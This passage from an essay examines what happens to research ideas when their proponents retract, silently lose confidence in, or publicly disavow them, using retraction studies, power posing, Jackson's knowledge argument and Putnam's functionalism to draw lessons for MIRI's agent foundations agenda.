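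Both studies use PubMed's algorithm to define a field's boundaries, so their results are reasonably comparable. A field's total output stayed level or rose slightly after a leader died, but fell by about a quarter after a retraction. Some of the scientists responsible for a retraction also leave the field, but the contrast still suggests that bad news about a result harms a field more than losing an important person does.

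How closely an exit resembles a retraction depends on what the proponent has found wrong. MIRI never named an incorrect result in agent foundations, and nobody accused the team of misconduct, so its exit belongs with the retractions that left the results usable, where neighbouring work lost nothing. But someone who heard only that MIRI's research had "failed" could not tell this, just as a reader of a vague retraction notice cannot tell what went wrong. Azoulay and colleagues complain that such notices often obscure the reason for the retraction, and they recommend a standard set of categories. Proponents who leave an agenda could similarly say, in a sentence or two, whether they had found an error, lost hope in the method, run out of time or found something better to do.

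The harm from retractions kept growing for years with no sign of recovery, whereas substantial forum posts on agent foundations dipped for only one half-year after the team left MIRI. The post counts are small, however, and posting takes far less commitment than writing a biomedical paper. Losing funding is a greater worry in a field with few funders. NIH has many panels, so one panel's suspicion need not end a line of research, but agent foundations could lose most of its income if one donor reacted the same way.

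### Researchers who lose confidence and say nothing

Retractions and public exits cover only the cases outsiders can see. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which collected statements from psychologists who no longer trusted one of their own published findings. The researchers also surveyed people in several disciplines and concluded that such losses of confidence are common but rarely become public.

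If that is right, a proponent's silence is weak evidence in an idea's favour. Suppose a published finding is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and its author privately loses confidence in it with probability 0.1 if it is sound and 0.6 if it is not. If every author who lost confidence said so, silence would raise the probability that the finding is sound from 50 to 69 percent. If only one in ten said so, silence would raise it to just 51 percent. A public disavowal would lower the probability from 50 to 14 percent in both cases, provided that authors who lose confidence are equally willing to say so whether or not the finding is sound.

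If two proponents have lost the same amount of hope in their agendas but only one says so publicly, outsiders comparing the agendas will rate the candid proponent's lower, even though the two differ only in candour. This will also discourage other researchers from admitting their doubts.

Rohrer and colleagues' findings apply only partly to alignment. A psychologist who doubts an old experiment can move on without telling anyone, but an organisation that drops its main programme has to explain itself to staff and donors. Alignment researchers also often publish when they change their minds, as Turner did with the power-seeking theorems and Barnes and Christiano did with debate. An individual with a small grant and an agenda under their own name is probably more like the psychologists, but with more to lose by admitting doubts, since the next grant may depend on the same few people.

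### Authors who rejected their own ideas

In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published a study of power posing, the idea that holding an expansive posture, such as standing with hands on hips, increases confidence and lowers stress. Cuddy's TED talk on the subject drew tens of millions of views. In September 2016, Carney announced that she did "not believe that 'power pose' effects are real" (Fortune, 2016). She cited later studies that had failed to support the original findings and argued that the original study was flawed.

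In her statement, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*, she acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree but said that evidence against the effect had been mounting since early 2015. According to the blog Why Evolution Is True (2016), she also discouraged other researchers from spending more time on the effect and admitted that the study had involved p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that looks best. If an effect does not exist and researchers run five independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 percent.

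Carney's statement disclosed analyses that had been left out of the 2010 paper, so it gave readers new information about the evidence as well as her opinion of it. Other researchers had already failed to reproduce the results, so it is hard to say how much her change of mind contributed to the idea's loss of credibility. Power posing still had a champion in Cuddy, who was much better known to the public than Carney.

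Frank Jackson rejected his own knowledge argument, which did not rest on any data. The argument is about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learnt every physical fact about colour vision from a monochrome screen. When she leaves the room and sees colour for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see it. If she does, then the physical facts are not all the facts, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

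Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s. He later wrote in *Mind and Illusion* that he had "capitulated" to the majority of philosophers, who side with science when it conflicts with their intuitions. His new explanation relied on representationalism, which *Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?* summarises as the view that an experience consists entirely in representing things as being a certain way. Jackson thought physical science could explain representation.

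Other philosophers did not simply follow Jackson in rejecting the knowledge argument. *Jackson's apostasy* (2002) examined his reasons and found that his direct argument subtly assumed what it was meant to prove, and that he had not adequately explained why the original intuition was so strong. *There's Something About Mary*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a collection of twenty essays on the knowledge argument that includes Jackson's early papers defending it and three later ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, some philosophers still defend the argument, and those who reject it often disagree about where it goes wrong.

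In the 1960s Hilary Putnam helped introduce functionalism, the view that what makes a state a pain or a belief is the role it plays in a system, not what the system is made of. By the late 1980s he was arguing against it. Functionalism remained one of the main theories of mind, partly because other philosophers, such as David Lewis and Jerry Fodor, had long since developed their own versions.

These cases differ mainly in what the author knew that others did not. Jackson had no private information about Mary. When he recanted, the only new evidence for anyone who had thought through each step of the argument was his new objection, which they could also examine. Carney knew how her team had analysed its data, so her disavowal deserved more weight than his.

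The philosophers' ideas survived partly because other people defended them, but power posing shows that a famous defender cannot make up for failed experiments. Defenders matter most when the question is still open, because they answer objections and keep teaching the idea to students. Jackson's argument also benefited from its opponents, since every physicalist had to explain what happens to Mary.

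We can't infer from these three cases how often ideas survive. Jackson and Putnam are famous examples partly because their ideas lasted. If a philosopher dropped an argument and everyone then forgot it, nobody would think to include it here.

MIRI's research included both kinds of work. The theorems of logical induction are public, like Jackson's argument, while the unpublished 2017 directions are closer to Carney's unreported analyses. Outsiders can only partly judge whether the remaining problems of agent foundations are tractable, because they can read the results but not most of the failed attempts.

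Philosophers also had an advantage that agent foundations lacks. Universities pay them to teach, so they can write about Mary without a grant. The five-and-ten problem could probably survive in a similar way, as a puzzle that people discuss in seminars and in their spare time. But a theory of corrigibility would take years of full-time work that somebody would have to fund.
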